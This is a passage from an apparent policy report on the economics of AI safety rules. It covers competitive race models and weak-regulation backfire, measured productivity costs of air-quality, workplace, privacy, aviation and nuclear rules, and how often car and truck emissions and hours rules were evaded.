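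If all developers are alike, cheaper computing lowers safety when θ > α/β and raises it when θ < α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the price of computing falls, and each developer doubles both kinds of spending. Safety, measured as the odds against a disaster, is then multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If those odds start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, they fall to about 7.6 to 1 (88%) when θ = 1.5 and rise to 10.7 to 1 (91%) when θ = 0.5. Where θ is high, developers could keep their systems equally safe by shifting spending from performance to safety, but any developer that did so alone would lose ground to its competitors.

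This makes subsidies hard to design. A large enough subsidy for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because it puts the developer so far ahead that it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. So can subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals, since the rivals may spend less on safety to keep up.

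The weakest assumption is that the prize is fixed. If better AI earns more money even without competition, a developer with an enormous lead still has a reason to put performance first, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result about large subsidies would then not strictly hold. They also checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values rather than proving them. Nobody has a good estimate of θ. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend in the performance lost to safety training as models grew. This is weak evidence that θ may be low for trained refusals, but we can infer little from it about more demanding kinds of safety.

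### Rules for only one firm in the chain

Trouble can also arise between companies that aren't rivals. A company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, say for hospitals, both contribute to the safety of the final product, but each would like the other to do the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

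In the simplest example, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The developer goes first, and the specialist builds on its work. The results below assume that they split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
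| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and the final product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 regardless, so the developer contributes nothing and the specialist does all the work for almost no profit. With an equal split of revenue, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, and a minimum of 0.38 would cut it by almost a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the two firms bargain over the split, and safety again falls to 0.49. They prove that for any split that gives both firms a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

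Applying the strong rule to both firms doubles safety and raises each firm's profit by a third. The firms can't reach this outcome by agreement alone. Once the developer had contributed 0.5, the specialist would add only 0.25 and earn 0.31 instead of 0.25. The developer would then earn 0.125, less than with no rule. Foreseeing this, the developer would refuse. An enforced rule lets each firm rely on the other to contribute, so both might reasonably lobby for it.

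The benefit depends on enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that everyone obeys. The specialist gains from the rule but would gain a further 0.0625 by secretly doing less than it requires, so a firm can sincerely support a rule and still have a strong reason to break it. If concealment costs nothing and the chance of punishment is 20%, the sanction must be 0.31, or 125% of the specialist's profit, to cancel out that further gain.

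The assumption that safer products earn more is the most open to doubt. If they didn't, the minimum would be purely a cost to both firms, and neither would welcome it.

### Customers who pay for safety

For some kinds of safety the assumption is reasonable. A company that hands its accounts to an AI agent wants one that won't invent invoices or delete records, and will pay more for it. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if buyers think only safe systems perform well, θ is close to zero or even negative, and the safety tax disappears. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. Even there, a maker whose cars can drive themselves in cities as well as on motorways offers a better product but has to spend more to keep it equally safe.

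Buyers mostly pay for their own safety, however. A hospital gains nothing when its AI refuses to help a stranger make a poison, and it may suffer if the filter also blocks a toxicologist's questions. Competition therefore rewards developers for reliability, while the protection of outsiders depends on law or conscience. DALL·E 2's stricter limits, for example, mainly protected people other than its users, and it was less widely adopted than its rivals. The argument that safety attracts customers also lacks figures. The models of Jensen and of Laufer assume that customers want safety, without measuring what they pay for it.

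Customers' willingness to pay more for safety deters evasion only if they are likely to discover it, because an evader can otherwise charge the higher price too. Suppose a precaution costs 5% of revenue and customers pay 3% more for products that have it. Complying then costs an honest firm a net 2%. But a firm that falsely claims to take the precaution also receives the extra 3%, so cheating still saves it 5%, less the cost of keeping up the pretence. If customers learn the truth, the firm may lose the extra 3% and many of its customers.

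## Productivity losses from regulation in other industries

The race models take the size of the safety handicap as given, and most measurements of it for AI are only a year or two old. Economists and engineers have spent decades measuring what safety rules cost factories, airlines and power companies. The cost can be larger than supporters of such rules often assume. Workplace inspections in California had no detectable cost, but safety rules account for a disputed share of a severalfold rise in the price of American nuclear reactors.

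### Factories under stricter air-quality rules

*The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) uses nearly 1.2 million yearly observations of about 189,000 American factories from 1972 to 1993 to measure total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given quantity of capital, labour and materials. Equipment that cleans a chimney's smoke counts as capital, and the person who files the emissions reports counts as labour, but neither adds to what the plant sells, so a rule that requires them lowers measured productivity.

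The Clean Air Act put similar factories under different rules, which made it possible to compare them. Each year, every American county either met or failed a national standard for each of four pollutants: ozone, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and airborne particles. In a county that failed, heavy emitters of that pollutant faced much stricter rules. New and expanding plants had to reach the lowest achievable emissions regardless of cost, and offset the rest with cuts elsewhere in the county. Existing plants had tighter limits and more inspections. In counties that met the standard, regulators took a plant's costs into account. Factories that were not heavy emitters were exempt from these rules in every county.

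When a chemical plant's county failed the ozone standard in 1980, for example, Greenstone and colleagues compared the plant's productivity with its productivity in years when the county passed. They used clean factories in the same county to remove the effect of other local shocks, such as a recession, and allowed for trends in each industry and region. Wind can carry pollution hundreds of miles, so a county often failed for reasons unrelated to how well its own factories were doing.

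Polluting plants that stayed open produced 2.6% less from the same inputs when the stricter rules applied, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The main estimates ranged from 2.3% to 4.4%. The most detailed calculation gave the highest figure, but it overloaded the Census Bureau's computers, so the researchers used a simpler one. The losses also lasted beyond the first year. In a sample of established plants, the loss was 1.7% when the researchers counted only the current year's rules and 3.1% when they included the effects over the next two years.

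### How the estimate rises to 4.8%

The 2.6% figure understates the loss because the census records a factory's revenue but rarely its physical output. If a plant's output falls from 100 tonnes to 96 and it raises its price by 1.4%, its revenue falls by only 2.7%. A researcher who sees only revenue therefore misses a third of the loss.

Ready-mixed concrete is one of the few products for which the census records both quantity and revenue. Under the stricter rules, concrete plants' productivity fell by 0.6% when measured by revenue. But their prices rose by 2.7%, which implies that they produced 3.3% less concrete from the same inputs, although that estimate is not statistically significant. To correct the 2.6% figure for all polluting industries, Greenstone and colleagues looked at prices and productivity in 459 industries over several decades. When productivity fell by 1%, prices typically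 rose by 0.35%, so revenue reflected only 65% of the loss. Dividing 2.6% by 0.65 gives an estimated productivity loss of 4.0%.

The other correction is for plants that closed. The stricter rules raised the share of polluting plants closing each year by 0.4 percentage points, from an average of about 3.7%, and the plants hurt most by the rules were probably the most likely to close. If 6 plants in 100 close, all from the worse-performing half, the plant in the middle of the original 100 becomes 44th from the bottom among the 94 survivors. The difference between that plant and the new middle one shows how much the closures make the productivity loss look smaller than it was. Greenstone and colleagues made this comparison separately for groups of plants with similar productivity, and it added 0.7 to 0.8 points to the estimated loss. Stronger assumptions about the closed plants would have made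 the correction about three times as large.

Adding 0.8 to 4.0 gives the published estimate of 4.8%. (The paper's conclusion describes the corrections in the opposite order, which would give 5.1%.) The loss came to about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of the profits of all American factories, including those not subject to the stricter rules. An individual plant with a 10% profit margin that produced 4.8% less from the same inputs would lose nearly half its profit if its prices stayed the same, or about a third if it raised them by the usual amount.

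Even the 4.8% figure covers only the difference between factories under strict rules and those under looser ones, so it leaves out any cost that the Clean Air Act imposed on every factory.

Losses also varied widely between industries. Before the corrections, makers of organic chemicals lost 16.8%, producers of nonferrous metals 6.3%, and makers of rubber and plastics 2.4%, while pulp and paper mills gained 2.5%. The earlier sanction example assumed that hiding a breach costs 1% of revenue and that the chance of punishment is 20%. On those assumptions, and if revenue falls by the same percentage as output, the break-even sanction is 19% of a year's revenue for the average plant, which loses 4.8%, and 79% for the chemical makers. A sanction based on the average plant would therefore leave the chemical makers with a strong reason to evade.

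Refineries seemed to gain productivity from the carbon monoxide rules. Across all heavy emitters, those rules were associated with a 1.7% rise in productivity, but the rise almost disappeared when Greenstone and colleagues used a stricter definition that excluded refineries. Refineries lost productivity under the sulphur dioxide rules, however, and the combined effect on them was a fall of 0.5%, too small to distinguish from zero. The carbon monoxide rules may have led refineries to run their plants better. But the effects are hard to separate because many refineries faced rules on several pollutants at once, and revenue-based figures would also show higher fuel prices as higher productivity.

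### Workplace inspections and privacy rules

Safety enforcement can be cheap, according to an unusually fair test in which California inspectors chose some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that the inspectors could have chosen but did not. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on the firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

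Both groups had to obey the same safety rules, so the comparison measures the cost to a firm of being inspected and fixing what the inspector finds, not the cost of the rules as a whole. The comparison could also have missed a small loss. Greenstone and colleagues needed more than a million observations to measure a 2.6% loss with reasonable precision, so 409 pairs of workplaces would probably not reveal a 1% or 2% fall in sales.

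Still, the result supports spending on inspection. More frequent visits raise the detection probability, p, and here they made workplaces safer without visible harm to the firms. Employers also got part of the benefit, because they pay for injuries through compensation insurance. An AI developer gets no comparable saving from a filter that protects outsiders.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, shows how a rule can make one input much more expensive while barely affecting total costs. Since 2018, it has required firms to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it, and delete it on request. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández et al., 2024) tracked firms' use of a large cloud-computing provider from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, firms operating only within the EU stored 26% less data and used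 15% less computing than similar American firms.

The researchers then calculated that data would have to become 22% more expensive for firms to cut back in this way. Firms could not simply replace data with more computing, because they need the two together. But data made up only 23% of their spending on data and computing, so the combined cost of the two rose by 3.9%. Since most firms spend far more on staff, buildings and equipment, total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing. Across all EU firms in those industries, this came to €18.1 billion a year.

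The same calculation gives a much larger cost increase for an AI developer, which spends heavily on computing. If a rule raised the price of computing by 22% and computing made up half of a developer's costs, total costs would rise by 11%.

Demirer and colleagues counted only costs that vary with a firm's production. They left out multinational companies and any effect on innovation, though they cite other research finding that the GDPR drove some apps off the market and discouraged the development of new ones. Cost increases were smaller for larger firms, consistent with CEPS's figures for the AI Act.

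### The second pilot

Normal commercial flights always have two pilots, and the second is a form of human oversight that airlines pay for. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has studied whether flying with one pilot could be equally safe. Hansman's *Single Pilot Operation* starts from the hypothesis that one pilot could reliably manage a normal flight with current or near-term technology. If so, airlines pay for the second pilot mainly because of the rare flight that isn't normal, just as the invoice business has a reviewer for the rare false invoice.

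Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of what the two-pilot rule costs, but two figures allow a rough guess. For large business and charter jets, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, puts the cost of the crew at $1,339 an hour, of which the co-pilot's pay and benefits appear to account for $556, or 42%. UTED's *Single Pilot Operations* says the crew can make up as much as 13% of an airline's operating costs excluding fuel. Multiplying the two percentages puts the second pilot at up to about 5% of those operating costs.

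This is close to the upper limit for wages, because the 13% is a maximum, may include cabin crew, and would be lower with fuel included. But Hansman also lists training, accommodation and less flexible scheduling among the costs of a second pilot. *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, argues that airlines would lose some or most of the savings from removing one. The union has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots, but its point that hackers could jam the signals of a more automated aircraft suggests a new expense.

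Airline profits are so thin that a few percent of costs matters a great deal. UTED gives an average return fare of $351 for 2017 and a worldwide profit of about $7.50 per passenger. If the second pilot accounts for roughly 5% of costs, the rule costs airlines an amount comparable to the industry's whole profit.

Airlines nevertheless accept it, probably for reasons that have little to do with the size of c. The rule also applies to their competitors, so they can pass much of the expense on in fares. An airline would also find it very hard to hide a missing pilot from its cabin crew, ground staff and remaining pilot, whereas Firm B could hide its missing reviewers much more easily.

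Because flight times have changed little, the cost of a second pilot has stayed fairly predictable, unlike the cost of human review for AI.

### Nuclear reactors

The cost of building a nuclear reactor in the United States rose severalfold within about two decades. This is usually measured by the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the overnight cost rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Reactors that were half-built at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

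Pielke mostly blames rules that changed during construction. American regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and building practice in 1971 and 143 in 1978. They often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, and workers sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work. The Institute for Progress says most observers attribute the rising cost of labour to growing regulation. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* criticises supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation significantly affected costs.

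In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined the construction costs of 107 American plants and found several causes for their rise. Even plants of the same standard design became more expensive as companies built more of them, and in three designs out of four the first plant was the cheapest. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Pielke links this figure to regulation, but supervision also costs more when a site is badly run.

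Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure that holds in radioactive material during an accident, to separate the causes. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures that interrupted the work. Research and development accounted for roughly another 30%, mainly through a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40% came from worsening performance on site, such as workers waiting for tools and materials.

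These shares depend on the researchers' judgement about what caused each change. The 30% is probably too low for the building, because the new design was itself partly meant to improve safety. It also may not apply to the rest of the plant, since the building's direct costs were only 3–4% of the total in 1976 and 1987. If interruptions for safety caused 30% of the 2.8-fold rise around Three Mile Island, they would have added 54% to the cost of a reactor. If regulation caused the entire rise, it added 180%. Both figures are far above any measured in the factories.

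The United States was an outlier in the size of this increase. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results. Costs rose much less in several other countries and fell in South Korea, where one state-owned company built the same design repeatedly. Pielke puts South Korean costs at about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 and $1,690 for two reactors begun in 1997, with a slight rise after that.

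Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that Lovering's team had chosen its data selectively and that overnight costs leave out interest. Without interest, the figures miss part of the cost of a rule that doubles construction time, because the owner pays interest for much longer before selling any electricity. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost about $35 billion in total by Pielke's figures, or $15,700 per kilowatt, while their overnight cost was about $10,800 per kilowatt.

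South Korea's low costs might also reflect looser requirements. Heikkilä (2025), in *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules*, modelled two related South Korean designs, one of them adapted to European rules with a second containment wall and a "core catcher" to hold molten fuel after an accident. The European version cost $10,400 per kilowatt, 42% more than the other version's $7,300. Part of the gap is due to the European version's lower electricity output, and Heikkilä says that the regulatory share is hard to separate. The core catcher alone delayed work on the upper structure of the containment building by ten months.

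Judging by South Korea's record, nuclear safety rules probably do not always have to triple the price of a reactor. In the United States, changes to the rules probably added the most expense, because builders can plan for a strict rule but not for one introduced during construction. AI developers could face the same problem. If a regulator changed its safety requirements in the middle of a six-month training run, a developer might have to repeat months of work, whereas meeting the same requirements from the start might have taken a few days. South Korea's programme, though cheap, also had compliance problems, and a 2012 scandal over parts certification delayed several plants.

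### Firms and products missing from the data

Most cost studies look at surviving firms and completed products. Greenstone and colleagues could correct for factories that closed, because those had once appeared in the census, but not for factories that never opened. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that American companies began building only two nuclear projects between the 1990s and 2020, each with two reactors. The projects were Vogtle and South Carolina's VC Summer. VC Summer's owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and an average over completed reactors leaves that money out. Similarly, comparisons of regulated and unregulated AI models will omit the models that developers never train because of a rule, as well as the sales that firms give up by staying small enough to escape one.

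Evasion also lowers the average loss that studies measure. Suppose a rule reduces a compliant firm's output by 6%, and a third of firms secretly ignore it and lose nothing. A study of all the firms will find an average loss of 4%. Using that figure to set the sanction would underestimate the incentive to evade by a third. The error is largest where evasion is common, as it has been with some vehicle emissions rules.

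Forecasts made before a rule takes effect can instead be too high. A company that opposes a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost, and even an honest forecaster may not foresee the cheaper methods that engineers find once they have to comply. Critics of the AI Act, for example, applied the 17% estimate for high-risk systems to the whole economy. In surveys from the time the GDPR took effect, the estimated cost of compliance was $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Demirer and colleagues later estimated that a service company with costs of €50 million a year pays about €80,000 a year more under the GDPR. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the surveys may include one-off expenses that the later estimate leaves out, but the difference is very large.

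Forecasts of nuclear construction costs have mostly been too low. American plants begun after 1970 exceeded their expected overnight cost by an average of 241%, and workers at recent sites placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed. These forecasters usually wanted someone to approve and finance a reactor, so it helps to ask what a forecaster stands to gain. An AI developer lobbying against a safety rule will tend to overstate its cost, while one trying to convince a regulator that its voluntary safeguards are affordable may understate their cost.

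### Whether a rule can pay for itself

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules can make firms more productive by forcing them to rethink how they work, a claim that became known as the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that has to reduce its fumes might discover that it was losing raw material through the chimney, and save more on materials than it spends on the new equipment. Critics usually object that a profit-seeking firm would have looked for this waste without a law. Porter's argument therefore depends on managers overlooking savings, which is plausible in a large organisation.

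The hypothesis predicts that polluting plants should become more productive under stricter rules, but Greenstone and colleagues found that on average they became less productive. The exceptions were refineries under the carbon monoxide rules and pulp and paper mills, whose gain was worth about $0.6 billion a year, compared with a loss of $9.2 billion for organic chemicals. When researchers examine many combinations of industry and pollutant, a few are likely to show gains by chance. Greenstone and colleagues conclude that the data contradict the claim that the rules cost the regulated firms nothing.

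Regulators in that period usually told factories which equipment to install, which left little room for the inventive solutions Porter had in mind. A rule that sets a target and lets firms choose how to meet it might do better. The workplace inspections fit a milder version of the hypothesis, since the firms saved on compensation and the researchers detected no losses.

Some AI safety work has also offset its own cost, such as the training that made people prefer InstructGPT to a much larger model. But no law required OpenAI to do that work, which is consistent with the objection to Porter that firms will make profitable improvements without regulation.

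### Which cases resemble rules on AI

| Rule | Measured penalty | Method | Closest AI constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety inspections | None detected | Random choice of workplaces, 409 pairs | Audits and inspections |
| GDPR | 0.1–0.6% of production costs | EU firms compared with American ones, plus a cost model | Record-keeping and rules on training data |
| Air-quality rules | 2.6% of output, or 4.8% corrected; from a 16.8% loss to a 2.5% gain by industry | Same plants under strict and looser rules | Required filters and safety training |
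| Second pilot | Up to about 5% of costs excluding fuel | Rough multiplication of two cost shares | Human approval |
| European reactor requirements | Up to 42% per kilowatt | Engineering model of two designs | Safety features required before release |
| American reactor rules around 1979 | Somewhere between 54% and 180%, very uncertain | Costs before and after, with a disputed share for regulation | Licences, and requirements that change during development |

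The air-quality study is the most useful comparison for safeguards. Pollution equipment, like a chatbot filter, protects outsiders and adds nothing that most customers want to buy. The losses were also very uneven, as they were for Claude Fable 5's filters. The comparison is weaker on cost, because a factory has to install and run its equipment at every site, while a developer can copy a finished filter to every user and may keep making it cheaper, as Anthropic did.

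The comparison with inspections and privacy rules works well for ordinary businesses that use AI but poorly for the companies that develop it. A shop or insurer that keeps better records about its AI system might well lose less than 1% of its productivity. A frontier developer is much more exposed to any rule on data or computing, and inspectors would have more trouble finding hidden weaknesses in a model than an unguarded machine.

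The nuclear comparison is the weakest. Much of the rise in construction costs came from pouring concrete and managing thousands of workers, which training a model doesn't involve. The comparison is more useful for judging the effect of changing requirements midway than for estimating the size of the penalty. The two-pilot figure is also weak, because it rests on a poor source and on a type of jet that airlines don't fly.

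None of the cases involves competition in which a firm falls further behind over time. A factory that loses 4.8% of its output to a rule is still about 4.8% behind ten years later. A developer whose research runs 4.8% slower than its rivals' falls another two and a half weeks behind every year, so it could eventually struggle to withstand a penalty that most factories survived.

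## How often vehicle and trucking rules were evaded

The studies of factories and reactors measured what safety rules cost but could not measure how many people secretly broke the rules. For a few American rules on cars and trucks, regulators and researchers have measured both the cost and the evasion, at least roughly. Obeying could cost as little as a few cents a gallon, yet millions of people still evaded the rules.

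### Seven cents a gallon

From 1975, most new cars in the United States had a catalytic converter, a device that removes pollutants from the exhaust. Lead ruins the converter, so these cars had to run on unleaded fuel, but filling stations still sold leaded fuel for older cars. *Protecting Our Air*, a 1984 issue of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) magazine *EPA Journal*, reports that leaded was seven cents a gallon cheaper. A gallon cost a little over a dollar, so complying added about 6% to a driver's fuel bill. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles to the gallon would have saved $35 a year by misfuelling, or using leaded fuel in a car that required unleaded.

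The Los Angeles Times' *Smog Control Abuse Cited* reported on an EPA survey of 4,426 cars and light trucks in 14 cities. Fourteen percent were running on leaded fuel when they required unleaded, and 22% showed obvious tampering with their pollution controls. In another 29%, inspectors couldn't tell whether the damage was deliberate. An earlier survey, EPA's *Motor Vehicle Tampering Survey-1979* (1980), had found obvious tampering in 18% of vehicles, but it had many more doubtful cases (46.5%), so the true rate may not have risen.

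Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an analysis for the EPA, estimated that unleaded fuel cost refiners less than two cents a gallon more to produce, which accounts for little of the seven cents. They suggested that stations might be advertising cheap leaded fuel to attract customers, or taking a larger margin from buyers of unleaded, who were less likely to shop around. Drivers responded to the price at the pump. The c that matters for evasion is the cost to the person who decides whether to obey, and here it was more than three times the extra cost of producing unleaded fuel.

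Misfuelling also damaged the car, because lead fouled spark plugs and corroded exhaust pipes. According to EPA Journal, the carmakers' association estimated that every seven cents saved at the pump led to 26 cents of repairs. On those figures, the driver in the example would have done $130 of damage to save $35. Because the repair cost (e) was nearly four times the saving at the pump (c), a well-informed driver would have obeyed without any enforcement.

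About one vehicle in seven still used the wrong fuel. Many drivers may not have known about the damage, which appeared long after they had saved money on fuel. The estimate may also have been too high, since Schwartz and colleagues thought that most drivers might save less on maintenance than the extra they paid for unleaded fuel. A disadvantage that comes with evading a rule deters only people who know about it and believe it is real.

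Drivers had little else to fear. Federal law prohibited stations from putting leaded fuel into cars that required unleaded, but it didn't apply to owners who did so themselves. Forty states had their own laws. The EPA issued more than 500 citations for tampering in the year before September 1984. If 22% of the nearly 100 million vehicles that required unleaded fuel had been tampered with, as in the survey, that was about one citation for every 44,000 tampered vehicles. GAO's *EPA's Tampering and Fuel Switching Programs* (1979) had warned that active enforcement against tampering would require a large staff and would probably be impractical for the federal government.

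The EPA considered having every car inspected. At $6.50 per inspection, extending annual checks to the areas without them would have cost about $650 million a year, more than it would cost refiners to remove nearly all the lead from leaded fuel. The agency therefore cut the permitted lead from 1.10 grams a gallon to 0.10 by January 1986. It expected leaded fuel to become slightly more expensive to make than unleaded, which would remove the main reason to cheat. Schwartz and colleagues weren't sure that prices at the pump would follow. Still, it is often cheaper to reduce the cost of complying (c) for everyone than to catch enough evaders.

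### Why California's figure was so much lower

Surveys in California found far less misfuelling. Between December 1977 and July 1982, the state's Air Resources Board ran about half a dozen surveys in which observers watched drivers refuel. *Vehicle misfueling in California* puts the rate at about 2%, and *Vehicle Misfueling in California During 1979* (1980) gives 1.6% for 1979.

An observer at a pump sees a single refuelling, whereas an inspector who examines a car may find signs of leaded fuel burned weeks earlier. Routine users of leaded fuel are the most likely to be seen using it, which could explain why they apparently made up about three-quarters of the misfuelled vehicles in the 1979 survey. Suppose 1.5% of cars always use leaded fuel, and another 12.5% use it once in 25 visits. Observers would then see misfuelling in 1.5 + 0.5 = 2% of refuellings, and three-quarters of those cases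 would involve routine users, while inspectors could find traces in as many as 14% of cars.

This reconciles the figures only if a single tank of leaded fuel leaves traces for a long time. It also conflicts with EPA Journal, which described a similar share of owners as using leaded fuel regularly. Other differences in method probably contributed to the gap. Observers at public stations miss company fleets that fill up from private tanks, and some drivers may behave better when they notice they are being watched. An observer would also have counted a driver as compliant if the station was selling leaded fuel as unleaded, which the EPA accused eight Ohio businesses of doing. The EPA's figures relied on volunteers, and drivers who had used leaded fuel could decline the inspection, so the true rate may have been above 14%.

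*Patterns of Vehicle Misfueling in 1981 and 1982* (1984) used a third method, fuel diaries kept by 5,000 families, and also concluded that misfuelling was widespread. The inspections seem to be the better guide to how many people evaded, and the observations to how likely people were to evade on a given occasion. An AI developer's figures could differ in the same way, depending on whether it counted the share of requests meant to get past a safeguard or the share of customers who had ever tried to get past one.

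### Half a million pickup trucks

Modern diesel pickups have filters, catalysts and software that make them far cleaner than those of the 1980s. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that between 2009 and 2019 owners had these controls completely removed from about 557,000 of the heavier models, or about 15% of those originally equipped with them. In the agency's tests, trucks without the controls emitted at least 30 times as much nitrogen oxide, so the modifications had the same effect on air pollution as adding nine million trucks with working controls.

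The estimate comes from the sales records of companies that sold the necessary software, with each sale serving one truck. Investigators confirmed about 352,000 trucks this way, or 9% of the fleet. Staff added the rest to allow for missing records, assuming that a distributor accounted for 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales, depending on how many other sellers they could find. They left out 12 products for which they had no figures, and every truck whose owner had disabled only some of the controls. The EPA says the total covers only the tampering its investigations found, so the 15% could be too low. It could also be too high if staff allowed too much for missing records.

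Owners removed the controls to avoid the expense and downtime of maintaining them, to get more power, or to use less fuel. The EPA does not estimate the value of these gains, but an owner who pays for the parts and work must expect to gain more than that, and must also accept some risk to the truck's value. *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes* (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026) cites an engine industry representative who points out that a modified truck can be impossible to sell and that insurers may raise questions about it. Manufacturers can also void the warranty. About half of the owners removed the controls before the truck was four years old, which suggests that many weren't simply avoiding repair bills on an ageing truck.

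In 2020, the maximum civil penalty was $4,819 for an individual who tampered with a vehicle, $48,192 for a manufacturer or dealer who did so, and $4,819 for each illegal device. The federal government concentrated on the companies that made and sold the devices, and left enforcement against owners largely to the states. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency concluded 172 civil cases between fiscal years 2020 and 2023, with penalties of $55.5 million. Seventeen criminal cases resulted in $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months in prison.

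These figures allow a rough break-even test. If owners kept removing controls at the earlier rate of about 51,000 trucks a year, they modified about 203,000 during those four years. Dividing all $61.1 million in penalties by that number gives an estimated expected sanction for sellers, pF, of about $300 per truck. This estimate is probably too high because the penalties also covered other kinds of vehicles, though it leaves out prison and lost business.

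Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller makes $400 on each truck and an owner comes out $1,000 ahead after all expenses. The seller can expect to lose $300 of that $400, so selling is still profitable. At the maximum penalty of $4,819 per device, the EPA would have to punish one sale in 12 to remove the seller's profit. Deterring the owner with the maximum penalty for individuals would take a 21% chance of punishment, but for most owners the federal risk was close to zero.

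The sanction shrank further in January 2026, when the US Justice Department told prosecutors to drop their criminal cases over tampering with emissions software and to start no new ones. Roberts and Lockridge explain that tampering remains illegal and that civil penalties can still reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle. The department cited fairness and better use of its resources, and CBS News reported that the department also doubted whether the law made this kind of tampering a crime. EPA lawyers disagreed and warned that the change could weaken compliance.

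Criminal cases had produced only 9% of the money, so the decision barely changes the average fine. But it removes the threat of a federal prison sentence for software tampering. Troy Lake, whose company disabled the monitoring systems on at least 344 commercial trucks, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison before President Trump pardoned him in late 2025. Industry analysts say the fear of prosecution had made some repair shops wary of even servicing trucks that were already modified. If so, the threat of prison deterred more people than you would expect from a total of 54 months of prison time over four years.

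### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's evasion differed because one company made the decision for millions of vehicles. From the 2009 model year until September 2015, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software designed to cheat on official emissions tests. It put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Fines, settlements, buybacks and repairs cost the company more than €30 billion.

Estimates of what Volkswagen saved on each car vary. If it was €300, the total saving was €3.3 billion, about a ninth of the €30 billion the company eventually lost. A company that foresaw that loss would have complied if it put the chance of getting caught above 11%. Volkswagen's managers presumably thought the chance was lower, or expected a far smaller punishment, since no carmaker had paid so much for breaking emissions rules. The people who decided to cheat also didn't have to pay the €30 billion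 themselves.

The scandal broke after researchers measured the exhaust of a few cars on the road instead of in a laboratory. Every car of a given model had the same software, so a handful of tests exposed them all. Pickup owners each decide separately whether to break the rules, so catching one reveals almost nothing about the others. A large firm's evasion can therefore be riskier for the firm than the same breach is for any one of half a million owners, even if it lasts for years.

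### Truck drivers' hours

The United States has limited the working hours of long-distance truck drivers since 1937 to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. *‘Data Driven’ Review*, a review of a book on surveillance in trucking, notes that drivers, employers and customers have evaded the limits throughout that time when following them would have meant making less money. For most of that period drivers kept paper records, so they could easily understate their hours. From 18 December 2017, nearly all trucks had to carry an electronic log, which is harder to falsify, and the authorities began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018.

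Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the effect in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using data from four million roadside inspections and from all the crashes federal authorities recorded between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies had installed electronic logs years earlier, so they served as a comparison group for the small companies that had to switch to them.

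The logs reduced violations of the hours rules. The researchers' summary, MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, reports that the worst violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. Among drivers who owned and ran a single truck, the share of inspections that revealed a deliberate violation fell from 10.6% to 8.0%, then to 6.0%, before levelling off between 5% and 6%. Scott and colleagues suspect that it fell no further because roadside inspections are so rare that some drivers still find breaking the rules worth the risk.

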